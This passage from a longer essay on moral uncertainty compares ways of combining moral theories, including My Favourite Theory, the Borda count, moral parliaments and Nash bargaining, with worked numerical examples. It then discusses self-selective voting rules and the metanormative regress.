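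Gustafsson and Torpman answered with a rule for counting theories. Two theories count as one if and only if the decision-maker is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different actions. Suppose the two variants of T1 differ only about what parents owe their adult children. If she is certain she will never have children, the variants count as one theory and A wins. If she thinks she might, they count as two and B wins, even though the choice among A, B and C has nothing to do with children.

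MacAskill's counterexample is someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight to give the worst off. Her credence is spread over many versions, so utilitarianism can have the highest credence of any single theory, and My Favourite Theory would then follow it even where it conflicts with every version of prioritarianism. Gustafsson replies that if these versions intuitively belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. That is fair, but someone still has to specify the grouping, and the intuition about prioritarianism doesn't settle whether total and average utilitarianism belong together.

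A related method, My Favourite Option, chooses the option that is most likely to be permissible. Splitting T1 makes no difference, because both variants still favour A and their credences add up to 0.6. But this method also ignores how far an option falls short of the best. Gustafsson now rejects both methods because his objection to the Borda count, which concerns series of choices, applies to them too.

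### Counting places in the ranking

The credence-weighted Borda count uses more of each ranking and is also unaffected when a theory is split. B wins by 1.4 to 1.2 whether T1 counts as one theory or two.

It counts every step in a ranking equally, within a theory and between theories. Suppose T2 assigned 17 to A instead of 0. A would still be last on T2, so B would still win by 1.4 to 1.2, although A would be nearly as good as B on T2 and much better on T1. Someone using MEC would then choose B only if k were below about 0.15.

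This is not a criticism if the theories only rank options, the case for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, considers people whose theories supply different kinds of information. Before they can choose a rule, these people have to choose whether to add strengths to the theories that lack them, ignore the strengths in the theories that have them, or combine the theories in several stages. Tarsney tentatively defends the last option as the least bad.

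### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord developed the idea and tentatively favour a voting method called proportional chances. Each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities, since any vote for an option the majority dislikes could decide the outcome.

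A real lottery might select an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will follow, and then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

In the running example, T1 has 60 delegates and T2 has 40. If all delegates vote for their favourite, the lottery gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, which is worth 14.8 on T1 and 8 on T2. Nothing available is better than this lottery on both theories, so the delegates have no deal to make. A then wins outright if the option with the most votes is chosen, but has only a 60% chance if the lottery is actually run.

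If we add an option F that scores 15 on T1 and 12 on T2, both sides prefer it to the lottery, so all 100 delegates can agree on it. MEC also chooses F if k is between about 0.67 and 1.6. Newberry and Ord think a parliament's real advantage is in reaching compromises that MEC rarely or never recommends. For example, an option G that scores 12 on T1 and 11 on T2 looks tolerable on both theories, but if the options are A, B, C and G, then at every value of k MEC ranks A or B above G.

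Proportional chances would not select G either, because T1's delegates expect 14.8 without a deal and would refuse 12. Approval voting, in which delegates may vote for as many options as they like, could select it. If delegates approve every option that scores at least halfway between their worst and their best, all 100 approve G, 60 approve A, and 40 approve both B and C. If an option must score at least 80% of the way from worst to best, G gets no votes and A wins. Whether the parliament chooses the compromise therefore depends on the voting rule and, under approval voting, on the threshold delegates use.

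Newberry and Ord's own example shows how hard it can be to predict what the delegates would do. Kira must choose between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs' welfare also matters but clams' does not, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, while My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

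This is not obvious, because lentils are the worst dinner for the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, who have no reason to accept them in a single decision. The 20 delegates who oppose pork do not object to clams, and could offer to vote for linguine if the 40 gave up the pork pie. If Kira likes linguine nearly as much as pork pie and much more than lentils, both groups gain from this deal. The 30 delegates who care about pigs but not clams want linguine anyway, so it would win by 90 votes to 10. The remaining 10 delegates could prevent this only by offering something in another decision.

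Anyone who sets up such a parliament has to settle several things in advance:

- how many seats it has, since a theory with a credence of 0.4% gets no delegate in a parliament of 100
- which options are on the agenda, and how many decisions the delegates consider together
- how votes determine the result
- what delegates know, and what they may trade or threaten

*Metanormative Methods*, a guide by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which has built software for simulating moral parliaments, asks whether one worldview should be able to extort concessions from another. In a moral parliament, the decision-maker has to answer such questions, which the law answers in an ordinary parliament.

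Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament is a family of methods. They show that My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power, and that MEC is one in which delegates score every option and the option with the highest total wins. If the rules require delegates to score their theory's worst option 0 and its best 1, the parliament uses the same exchange rate as Lockhart's method of equal ranges. So a parliament avoids exchange rates only under some voting rules, and political theorists disagree about which rules are best. Newberry and Ord admit that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

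### Bargaining

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces voting with a bargain between theories, which makes the outcome precise enough to calculate. It adapts a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargains between people to give more credible theories more influence.

The model needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome that would follow if the parties failed to agree. Let u1 and u2 be the values of an option or lottery on the two theories, d1 and d2 the values of the disagreement point, and p1 and p2 the credences. Among the options and lotteries that neither theory ranks below the disagreement point, the solution is the one that maximises

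(u1 − d1)^p1 × (u2 − d2)^p2.

In the running example, C is worse than B on both theories, so only lotteries between A and B matter. If q is the chance of A, the lottery is worth 7 + 13q on T1 and 20 − 20q on T2. Suppose first that the disagreement point gives each theory the value of its worst option, which is 0 for both. The product to maximise is

(7 + 13q)^0.6 × (20 − 20q)^0.4.

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 7.8 / (7 + 13q) = 0.4 / (1 − q), so q = 5/13. The decision-maker should use a lottery that gives A about a 38% chance and B about 62%.

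The exchange rate has no effect on this. Multiplying all of T1's values by k multiplies every lottery's product by k^0.6, so the same lottery still comes first. Rethink Priorities claims in a footnote that the problem of comparing theories arises for Nash bargaining too, because the method multiplies gains. This appears to be mistaken, because the units cancel in a product but not in a sum. Splitting T1 into two identical halves has no effect either, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

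The disagreement point, however, has a large effect:

| If the theories fail to agree | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst value among A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Each gets its worst value among A and B | 7 | 0 | 60% |
| A lottery follows each theory with a chance equal to its credence | 14.8 | 8 | 60% |
| The more credible theory decides | 20 | 0 | 100% |
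| She does nothing, which T1 considers terrible | −13 | 0 | 0% |

T1 is in a weak position in the last row because it would lose so much without an agreement. In the row above, it already has its best outcome, so it has nothing to gain by conceding.

The first two rows differ only in whether C counts. Both theories rank C below B, and C has no chance of being selected, but counting it lowers T1's worst value from 7 to 0 and A's chance from 60% to 38%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a reason to set the disagreement point without options that are worse than another option on every theory. They add that MEC can avoid the same problem by normalising the theories' scales without such options.

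When two people bargain over a wage, failing to agree usually has a definite result, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor and has no obvious result of this kind. They advise choosing a disagreement point that makes the method's recommendations satisfactory. So a person who wants to know whether A should have a 38% or a 60% chance has to judge which of these is satisfactory before she can choose between the first two rows.

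She also has to accept lotteries as answers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss James, who is deciding how to divide a donation between a charity for poor people and one for animals. His two theories strongly favour different charities, and each values every extra pound to a given charity as much as the last. Under MEC, he should give everything to one charity unless the two score exactly the same. Under Nash bargaining, the answer can be to split the money in proportion to his credences, which many donors would find attractive. According to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

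But under this method, James could just as well gamble the whole donation. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, giving 60% of the money to one charity has the same expected value on each theory as a 60% chance of giving that charity all of it. The Nash product depends only on those expected values, so it is the same for both options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as content to toss a weighted coin. If they are right, the method supports the popular answer, splitting, for a reason that few people who favor splitting share.

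### One bargain or many

The result also depends on how many decisions go into one bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one over letting two die, but cares far more about extinction. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless, but cares far more about not killing. In each cell, the utilitarian value comes first:

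| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, and each theory's disagreement point is the option it considers worse, Jenny should toss a fair coin both times. It makes no difference that a theory cares more about one decision than the other, because each bargain covers only one decision. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each can give way on the one it cares less about. Jenny should then let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk. Together, these choices are worth 9 on both theories, while the two coin tosses have an expected value of 0 on both.

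Taking the decisions together is clearly better here, and the same reasoning suggests adding more decisions until the bargain covers her whole life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that only this largest bargain avoids an arbitrary boundary, but nobody could calculate it. Newberry and Ord face the same problem and suggest using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. Two sensible people could follow this reasonable advice and still draw the boundary in different places. MEC with a fixed exchange rate does not have this problem. If k is 1, it gives Jenny the same answer whether she takes the decisions separately or together, because neither decision affects the other's value on either theory.

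### The same worldviews under different rules

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users change the method of combining worldviews while keeping the worldviews themselves fixed. It scores each worldview on matters such as how much it values animals, future people and avoiding risk, then calculates how strongly each one supports various hypothetical charitable projects.

Rethink Priorities built one parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of them identified most with utilitarian forms of consequentialism, so two thirds of the delegates represent utilitarian views. The delegates considered nine projects, three each on global health and poverty, animal welfare, and global catastrophes.

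| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | Many projects, but little for standard global health work |
| Moral marketplace | Many projects, with the widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Nearly the same as moral marketplace |

Ranked choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes. In the moral marketplace, each worldview spends a share of the budget equal to its credence.

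These results are good evidence that the method matters, but some of the differences come from details of the software. In ranked choice voting, delegates choose among single projects rather than ways of dividing the budget, so that method could not have spread the money across projects. The result of approval voting depends on a threshold, which Rethink Priorities sets at 80% of what a delegate's ideal budget would achieve. Nash bargaining gives similar results to the marketplace because the software assumes that if bargaining fails, each worldview's share of the budget will be spent according to that worldview, and bargaining seldom produces a better deal.

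Rethink Priorities explains why deals between worldviews are rare. Suppose two worldviews each have a budget of $100, and neither's favourite project has any value under the other. Pooling the money gives a third project $200. This is better under each worldview only if the third project is more than half as good per dollar as that worldview's favourite. Few projects meet this condition when the worldviews place value on very different things.

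Assumptions about a project can matter as much as the choice of method. The Cassandra Fund, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, did badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament that represented every worldview equally. When Rethink Priorities made the fund's potential benefits ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not. The methods do sometimes agree. In a later parliament about animal welfare, Rethink Priorities found that the Borda count and ranked choice voting both selected shrimp.

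The simulation cannot show which method is right, because Rethink Priorities offers no correct budget to compare the results with. Rethink Priorities also chose the projects' default benefit sizes partly so that the projects would rank in an intuitive order under each worldview.

### Whether these commitments are easier to justify

The best argument for parliaments and bargaining is that they limit the influence of theories with enormous stakes. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, or over a billion for every person. Under MEC, even a tiny credence that insects can suffer may commit someone to spending her life on their welfare. In a parliament, this possibility gets delegates in proportion to her credence in it, regardless of the stakes.

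Bargaining has a similar effect. If there are only two options and each theory's worse option is the disagreement point, the solution selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Sophie, who had a 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying, would therefore have a 99% chance of lying to save her family.

The same feature causes trouble when the stakes under a less credible theory seem to deserve more weight. Suppose someone has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, and would enjoy meat only slightly more than the vegetarian dish. If the theories bargain over this decision alone, the result is a 60% chance that she eats meat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it might well be appropriate for her to refrain. Bargaining over many decisions together could produce that result, in exchange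 for concessions by the stricter theory elsewhere. But the stricter theory would then have a fixed amount of influence, used on the decisions that are most important by its own standards, which is close to the idea of equal say behind variance normalisation.

Bargaining does not completely prevent a theory with very little credence from taking over. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and the theory with 1% credence prefers A. Suppose again that, for this theory, no agreement is as bad as B. Bargaining then selects A with certainty if, on the 99% theory, the drop from A to the disagreement point is more than 99 times the drop from B to A. Conceding a little to avoid a disaster can be sensible in a real negotiation, but here the disaster exists only because the decision-maker chose that disagreement point.

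It is also unclear how much domination by high stakes should count against a method. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, any approach must let tiny chances of enormous gains dominate, be unreasonably timid about such gains, or make intransitive choices. Parliaments avoid domination partly by being intransitive, since their delegates' votes can form a Condorcet cycle.

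A defender can reasonably add that the rule for allocating seats is easier to justify than an exchange rate. "One delegate for each percentage point of credence" sounds fairer and less arbitrary than "one broken promise equals 400 car repairs", and few people would propose a different rule. The voting rule, the boundary of the bargain and the disagreement point lack this advantage, because each has several reasonable candidates that give different results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, but by the time they published the paper in a journal they considered the question open.

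The case for bargaining is stronger when the evaluators are people or departments that control their own money. If the departments of a charity fail to agree, each may spend its own budget, and anyone can check this by reading the charity's rules and accounts. Rethink Priorities defends its disagreement point on these grounds and admits that this disagreement point suits individuals less well.

An individual could look for a similar fact in her own habits. Suppose that whenever Alice cannot decide between the restaurant and the bed nets, she ends up at the restaurant. If that is the disagreement point, any theory that prefers the restaurant ranks every compromise below it. Bargaining would therefore always select the restaurant, however confident Alice was that she ought to buy the nets.

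## Using aggregation rules to choose among aggregation rules

People who disagree about which voting rule to use can vote on it. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives three examples. In 1918, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over a three-round majority system. In 1993, 53.6% of voters in New Zealand replaced first-past-the-post with a mixed proportional system. In 2011, 67.9% of British voters kept first-past-the-post instead of switching to instant run-off voting. But these votes needed a rule too. If a change had required two thirds of the vote, New Zealand's reform would have failed and Switzerland's would have passed by about a tenth of a percentage point.

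### Voting on the voting rule

In the running example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Majority rule elects A and the Borda count elects B. Suppose the five people know this, care only about the result, and must choose between the two rules. The three who rank A first want majority rule, and the other two want the Borda count.

Majority rule wins this vote by 3 to 2 if they hold it by majority rule. It also wins by 3 to 2 if they use the Borda count, since a first place is worth 1 point and a last place 0. A group that uses the Borda count would therefore vote to replace it with majority rule. Economists call a rule self-selective if it wins when people use it to choose from a menu of rules that includes it. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko (2006) regard failing this test as a kind of inconsistency.

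The Borda count fails in this way whenever it picks a different winner from majority rule. If one option beats all the others in pairwise votes but the Borda count picks another, most people prefer the first option and so prefer majority rule. When these two rules are the only ones on the ballot, the Borda count picks the one most people prefer, which is majority rule.

The result changes if we add a third rule, which elects the option that the fewest people rank first. Nobody would seriously propose this rule. In the example it elects C, so three people now rank majority rule first, the Borda count second and the new rule third, while the other two rank the Borda count first, the new rule second and majority rule third.

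| Rule used for the vote | Winner from the first two rules | Winner from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Majority rule | Majority rule |
| Borda count | Majority rule | Borda count |
| Fewest first places | Borda count | Fewest first places |

When all three rules are options, the Borda count selects itself by 7 to 6. Majority rule and the absurd rule also select themselves. Plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first places, would do the same if it replaced majority rule as an option, because it also elects A.

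All of them pass because each option now has exactly one rule that elects it. Voters therefore rank the rules in the same order as the options they elect, and any rule that treats the options alike must pick itself. Koray and Slinko give a larger example, in which 19 voters rank four options. The Borda count, majority rule, plurality voting and a two-round run-off each elect a different option, and each rule selects itself. If the voters had to choose between only the Borda count and majority rule, majority rule would win by 10 to 9, even under the Borda count.

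Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence for a rule. Whether a rule passes can depend entirely on which other rules are among the options, and rules that disagree with each other can all pass.

### Koray's theorem

In 2000, the economist Semih Koray considered a more demanding test. A rule passes only if, for every profile, it selects itself from every finite menu of neutral rules that contains it. Neutral rules are those that treat the options alike. Voters are indifferent between rules that elect the same option, and a rule counts as selecting itself if it wins under at least one way of breaking these ties. Koray proved that dictatorships are the only neutral rules that pass this test and also respect unanimity, which means electing any option that everyone ranks first.

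"Do whatever Ann wants" always chooses itself, because only Ann's ranking of the rules counts and no rule can give her anything better than her favourite option. A rule that always gives Ann her least favourite option also chooses itself, because she ranks that rule last and it picks whatever she ranks last. Only the requirement to respect unanimity excludes it. A rule can therefore choose itself in every possible election without having any merit.

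*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that the test is just as hard to pass when every menu contains only two rules. The proof helps explain why other rules fail. Suppose a rule elects A from a long list that also includes B, and some other neutral rule elects B from the same list. People's preferences between the two rules match their preferences between A and B, so to pass the test, the first rule must elect A when A and B are the only options. The same argument applies to every other option on the list, so the winner must beat each of the others one at a time.

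In Condorcet's cycle, no rule can win a majority vote against every alternative rule. Whichever of A, B and C a rule elects, two of the three people prefer the same alternative and would vote for a rule that elects it. The requirement that losing options should not affect the winner resembles Arrow's independence condition and leads to a similarly bleak result.

Much of the difficulty comes from how voters judge the rules. Koray and Slinko describe three people choosing among five options. Two rank them a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count elects b, with 9 points to a's 8, while a dictatorship of the first person elects a. If the group uses the Borda count to choose between itself and this dictatorship, the dictatorship wins by two votes to one. But the second person would be foolish to give the first permanent power just because they agree about one decision.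 The example is good evidence that people shouldn't choose a rule by its result in a single case, but much weaker evidence against the Borda count.

### Limiting the test

Koray and Slinko think it unreasonable to require a rule to beat rivals that no society would consider. They suppose that a constitution limits the available rules, for example by excluding any that violate the Pareto condition. With this restriction, some non-dictatorial rules pass the test.

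This change is sensible, and few people would object to excluding wasteful rules, but a constitution could exclude other rules too. Koray and Slinko assume that the constitution never excludes an option that somebody ranks first, and that an eligible option stays eligible when others drop out. Whether a rule selects itself now depends partly on the constitution, so whoever writes it has some influence over which rules select themselves.

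Another approach is to limit the profiles. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* considers only those with a "strong Condorcet winner", roughly an option that beats all the others by majority vote. Among rules that treat voters alike, treat options alike and respect unanimity, majority rule is then the only one that always selects itself. Plurality voting can fail to do so when, for example, five people choose among four options. Option x has two first places, and the others, including y, have one each. Everyone who does not rank y first ranks it second. Plurality voting elects x, but three people prefer y to x, so they would vote to replace plurality voting with a rule that elects y.

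The result in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* seems to support majority rule less strongly than the paper claims. May's theorem implies that, with two rules on the ballot, most sensible ways of counting the votes are majority rule. The test therefore checks whether each rule's winner could survive a majority vote against any alternative, which majority rule's winner can do by definition. A supporter of the Borda count could reply that a contest between two rules discards the information about other options that the Borda count was designed to use.

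Lotteries offer another way to avoid Koray's theorem. In *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera (2025) considers rules that give each option a chance of winning. He asks which of these rules, when used to choose among voting rules, would produce a lottery equivalent to the rule itself. He also requires a rule to treat all voters alike and all options alike, to give an option no chance if everyone prefers some other option, and never to reduce an option's chance because a voter ranks it higher. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to draw one voter at random and choose her favorite option.

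This is the proportional-chances lottery from the moral parliament, with voters in place of delegates. If the five people in the running example use it to choose a rule, each can pick her own dictatorship if her name is drawn. Each dictatorship then has a one in five chance, which is the lottery they started with. The method is fair in one sense, but it ignores all preferences below first place. If five people had different favourites but all ranked the same compromise second, the compromise would have no chance. Hermida-Rivera notes that a society that wants a stable rule and accepts his other conditions has only one alternative to this lottery, which is to use a different rule to decide whether to change rules.

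### Rules that would survive a vote

Constitutions often set one voting rule for ordinary decisions and a stricter one for amendments. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, explain why with a model in which people do not yet know what they will vote on. Each future vote is between the status quo and some change, and a voting rule is the number of votes a change needs to pass. Each person has a known chance of supporting a change, independently of the others, and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible.

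A rule is self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it under the rule itself. For example, a rule that requires three votes for any change is self-stable unless at least three people prefer the same alternative to it.

Some societies have no self-stable rule. Suppose three members of a group of five each have a one in two chance of supporting a change, a fourth has a one in three chance, and a fifth has a one in five chance. The table gives each person's chance of getting their way under each rule:

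| Votes needed | First three people | Fourth | Fifth | Who would change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 26.7% | All five prefer 2 |
| 2 | 68.3% | 58.3% | 48.3% | Two prefer 3 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | Three prefer 2 |
| 4 | 56.7% | 71.7% | 81.7% | Four prefer 3 |
| 5 | 50.8% | 67.5% | 80.8% | All five prefer 4 |

When changes need two votes, the fourth and fifth people can raise the requirement to three. The other three people can then lower it to two again, so the group could go back and forth indefinitely. Barbera and Jackson find that fewer than half of all possible societies, in a sense they make precise, lack a self-stable rule.

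A stricter rule for amendments solves the problem. If the group requires four votes to change its voting rule, majority rule stays in place, because only three people want to lower the number of votes needed for ordinary decisions and only one wants to raise it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has a self-stable pair of rules of this kind. Majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for amendments, is self-stable in every society, and no other rule for ordinary decisions has this property.

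That is a point in favour of majority rule, but stability isn't enough to show that a rule is a good choice. If the group of five requires unanimity for amendments, it will keep a requirement of two, three or four votes for ordinary decisions, whichever it starts with. The fifth person gets their way 48.3% of the time if two votes are required and 81.7% if four are. People also have to choose the rule for amendments. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock noticed this in 1962 and asked "How is the rule itself chosen?" They went on to emphasise unanimous consent. However, requiring unanimity lets anyone who benefits from the existing arrangement block a change, which is hard to defend if the arrangement was unfair to begin with.

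### Voting on principles

So far, the voters have judged rules only by how often they like the results. Many people would object to a dictatorship even if they usually agreed with the dictator. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, allow for such views by describing a decision as a combination of a profile, a rule and an outcome. Each person has an axiom, here meaning any condition that divides possible decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. One person's axiom might concern only the outcome, while another's might require a particular rule.

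A natural way to combine these views is to make the decision that the most people accept. Abramowitz and Mattei show that there may be no single rule that does this in every situation. To adapt their example, suppose an office serves either tea or coffee. Ann accepts any decision to serve the drink most people want that day, however the office reaches it. Bo accepts only a rule of always serving tea, and Cy only a rule of always serving coffee.

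On days when most people want tea, following the tea rule satisfies Ann and Bo. On days when most people want coffee, following the coffee rule satisfies Ann and Cy. But if the office switches between these rules according to what most people want, it is following the majority. That satisfies only Ann, because Bo wanted tea every day and Cy wanted coffee every day. Serving tea every day would be better, because it satisfies both Ann and Bo on days when most people want tea, and still satisfies Bo on the others.

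The office could hide the problem by telling Bo, on a day when it serves tea, that it follows the tea rule. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception, because Bo would be wrong about what the office would have done if most people had wanted coffee. He might find out only on a day when most people did want coffee.

This framework represents disagreements about voting rules better than a simple vote on their results. Someone who insists on independence of irrelevant alternatives, for instance, can say so directly. But counting acceptances is itself an aggregation rule, very close to approval voting. It gives everyone equal weight and ignores how strongly they object. Ann might be mildly disappointed by a decision that Cy considers outrageous, and someone would have to decide whether that difference should count.

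### Uncertainty about the rule for moral uncertainty

A single decision-maker may be unsure which aggregation rule to use. If her credences are 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, My Favourite Theory recommends A and the Borda count recommends B. If she finds both rules plausible, she seems to need a further rule for combining their recommendations. She will probably be unsure about that rule too, and about the rule for resolving that uncertainty. Several philosophers, including Weatherson and Sepielli, have discussed this regress.

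Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns it into an argument against internalism, the view that a norm of rational choice applies only to people who believe it, or at least believe what it implies about the case at hand. He calls rules for acting under moral uncertainty second-order norms, rules for acting under uncertainty about those third-order norms, and so on. The argument has three main premises:

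- An option is rationally permissible for someone only if a true norm permits it and her beliefs make that norm apply to her.
- If internalism is true, a norm that permits the option does not apply to someone who has any credence in a rival norm of the same order that forbids it, unless a higher-order norm applies to her and permits the option despite her doubts.
- A reasonable person should have at least a little credence, at every order, in some norm that forbids the option.

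Together, these premises imply that if internalism is true, a perfectly reasonable person is never permitted to do anything. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it. He states the argument for ideal thinkers, who can reason instantly and without effort but do not know every moral truth. He thinks the conclusion extends to ordinary people, since it would be strange if people who are less able to reflect were rationally required to reflect more.

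An internalist has most reason to question the second premise. Sepielli distinguishes between conscious doubt and a disposition to doubt. He would not bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking, while on a banjo he has to work it out. Similarly, someone might act on a rule without consciously doubting it, even though she would admit on reflection that it could be wrong. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people can act but does not show that they act responsibly. He still thinks it is better to take a leap of faith about a higher-order rule than about an ordinary moral one. That seems right in Susan's case, where weighing the two views about chimpanzees leads her to split the drug and so avoid a grave wrong, even if she cannot prove that she weighed them correctly.

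### When the levels converge

The regress would also be harmless if the rules at higher levels eventually agreed. Philip Trammell proved that they sometimes must. His result, which Tarsney considers the most promising argument of this kind, requires four things at every level:

- The decision-maker gives credence to only finitely many rules.
- Each rule is complete, so it gives every option a score whatever the scores at the level below.
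- All the scores are on the same cardinal scale.
- Each rule compromises. If the scores an option received at the level below differ, the rule gives it a score strictly between the lowest and the highest.

Each option then ends up with exactly one score, although reaching it may require levels above all the finite ones. The sequence of finite levels is enough if we also assume that small changes in the scores at one level cause only small changes at the next, and that the decision-maker accepts the same rule as correct at every level.

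Suppose two rules give A scores of 0.4 and 0.8. At the next level, a hopeful rule gives A the score three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest, which is 0.7, and a cautious rule gives it the score a quarter of the way, which is 0.5. Applying the same two rules to these new scores gives 0.65 and 0.55. The gap halves at each level, so it is below 0.001 after nine levels, and the scores approach 0.6. If every rule gives B a score of 0.56, A is ahead on both rules after three levels, and the decision-maker can choose A without choosing between the hopeful and cautious rules.

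This result is attractive because she can remain uncertain at every level and still know what to do. But the final score depends on which rules she takes seriously. If the hopeful rule went only halfway up, the scores would approach about 0.533 and B would win. Convergence shows that her beliefs about rules imply a definite answer, but it gives no reason to think those beliefs are correct.

The condition that every rule must compromise is also demanding. A rule that always takes the lowest score does not compromise. Suppose she has 99% credence in averaging the scores from the level below, weighted by her credences, and 1% credence in taking the lowest. If those two rules start by giving A scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the higher score falls by 1% of the remaining gap at each level and converges to 0.4, so a rule in which she has only 1% credence determines the answer. If she also has some credence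 in taking the highest score, the range of scores never shrinks. My Favourite Theory does not compromise either. Tarsney adds that an ideal thinker should probably give some credence to infinitely many rules, with no limit on the scores they assign, which can also prevent convergence.

For choosing an aggregation rule, the convergence result's most serious restriction is that it requires a shared scale. Suppose the decision-maker divides her belief equally between the Borda count and MEC with exchange rates set by equal variance. The Borda count puts B ahead of A by 0.2, and MEC puts A ahead of B by about 0.46. A wins if a Borda point counts the same as a unit of expected choiceworthiness, but B wins if it counts more than about 2.3 times as much. Instead of comparing T1 with T2, she now has to compare MEC with the Borda count, and the convergence result assumes she has already done that.

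MacAskill constructed a case in which the recommendation never settles without a fixed scale. There is a 5/23 chance that option X is better than option Y by 4 units, and an 18/23 chance that Y is better by 1. Maximising expected value favours X by 2/23. A rule that takes the square root of each gain before averaging favours Y by 8/23. The decision-maker has 18/23 credence in the first rule and 5/23 in the second. If she multiplies these scores by 23/2, the first rule favours X by 1 unit and the second favours Y by 4. This is the original problem with X and Y swapped, so repeating the procedure reverses the recommendation at every level. Trammell replies that a score must mean the same thing at all levels, so she is not free to rescale it. This requirement stops the reversals, but it is an assumption that the convergence proof does not establish.

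### A norm that applies whatever people believe

Tarsney proposes stopping the regress at the second order. In his view, the only norm of practical rationality that applies to everyone regardless of their beliefs is the enkratic principle, roughly that people should act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. To be specific, he assumes the principle is MEC. What someone should do then depends on how plausible she finds T1 and T2, but not on how plausible she finds MEC. If MEC favours B, she rationally ought to choose B, even if she is convinced that people should always follow their favourite theory.

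Tarsney responds to the charge that it is arbitrary to respect people's doubts about morality while ignoring their doubts about rationality. He argues that being rational in practice means responding properly to what one takes to be the reasons for and against each option. The fact that lying is wrong is such a reason, but it is not obvious that an option's being forbidden by a theory of rationality is a further reason against it. He also has a good objection to internalists who let certainty settle whether an option is rational. On their view, someone could make an option rational merely by becoming certain that it was, however foolishly she became certain.

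The regress argument supports the claim that some norm applies whatever people believe, but it does little to show which one. Weatherson takes it to support his view that people should simply do what the true moral theory requires. Someone could also stop the regress with My Favourite Theory or a moral parliament. Tarsney acknowledges that many norms could stop it and relies on his account of rationality to choose among them. Even with that account, he is inclined to prefer a principle weaker than MEC. It forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one.

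Stopping at MEC also doesn't settle the exchange rate. Tarsney favors MacAskill's universal scale, on which someone who is unsure about k is unsure between versions of one or both theories that differ in their stakes. She can then average over these versions as she does over theories, but she has to know which theory's stakes she is unsure about. Suppose she thinks k is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.3. MEC's choice then depends on which theory's stakes vary. If T2's stakes are fixed and T1's vary, a point on T1 is worth an average of 1.05 points on T2, so A wins by 12.6 to 12.41. If T1's stakes are fixed and T2's vary, a point on T2 is worth an average of about 1.01 points on T1, so B wins by about 12.28 to 12.

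### The value of learning which theory is correct

Another way to judge a rule is to ask whether someone who follows it would want to learn the truth. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, applies this test to uncertainty about whether it is rational to avoid risk. In his example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 units to her, or gamble it on a coin toss for a mug worth 96 and end up with nothing if she loses.

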